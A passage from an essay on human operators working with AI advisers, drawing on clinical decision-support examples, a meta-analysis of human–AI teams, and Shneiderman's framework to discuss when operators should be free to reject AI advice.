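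Studies of people working with AI suggest that this learning doesn't happen by itself. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper argues that researchers should design and test ways for people to learn from working with AI.

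For operator control, it is more relevant to compare the team with the person working alone. Suppose a clinician is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The AI has widened the clinician's control, because they now reach the right answer more often. But the clinician's refusals also make the team five percentage points less accurate than if the clinician always followed the AI. A manager seeing those numbers will be tempted to make the advice binding or remove the clinician from the decision, much as Bainbridge suggested replacing an operator who merely carries out instructions.

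As with terrain warnings, the freedom to refuse advice matters most when the operator has information the adviser lacks, such as the whoosh the clinical officer in Nairobi heard through her stethoscope. A useful adviser would therefore show the operator what its advice depends on, so they can check it against what they know.

Advice should also leave time for checking, and following wrong advice should do little harm. Shneiderman notes that in medicine, law and finance there may be time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague, which pilots and drivers often don't have. But mistakes in these fields can do more harm than a needless climb. A wrong drug can injure a patient, so a clinician can't adopt the pilot's rule of acting on a warning before checking it.

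The operator must also be able to manage when the adviser is absent or wrong. Shneiderman says his framework leaves open questions about the loss of skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant with little to do. The adviser could point out problems and let the operator work out the answer, like the highlighting in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues. That may help operators catch the adviser's mistakes sooner, but it wastes some of the adviser's ability when the adviser is much better than the operator.

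AI Consult already meets some of these conditions, since it lets the clinician think first and most of its red alerts are sound. Its red alerts about tests don't meet them, because they didn't indicate where the mistakes were.
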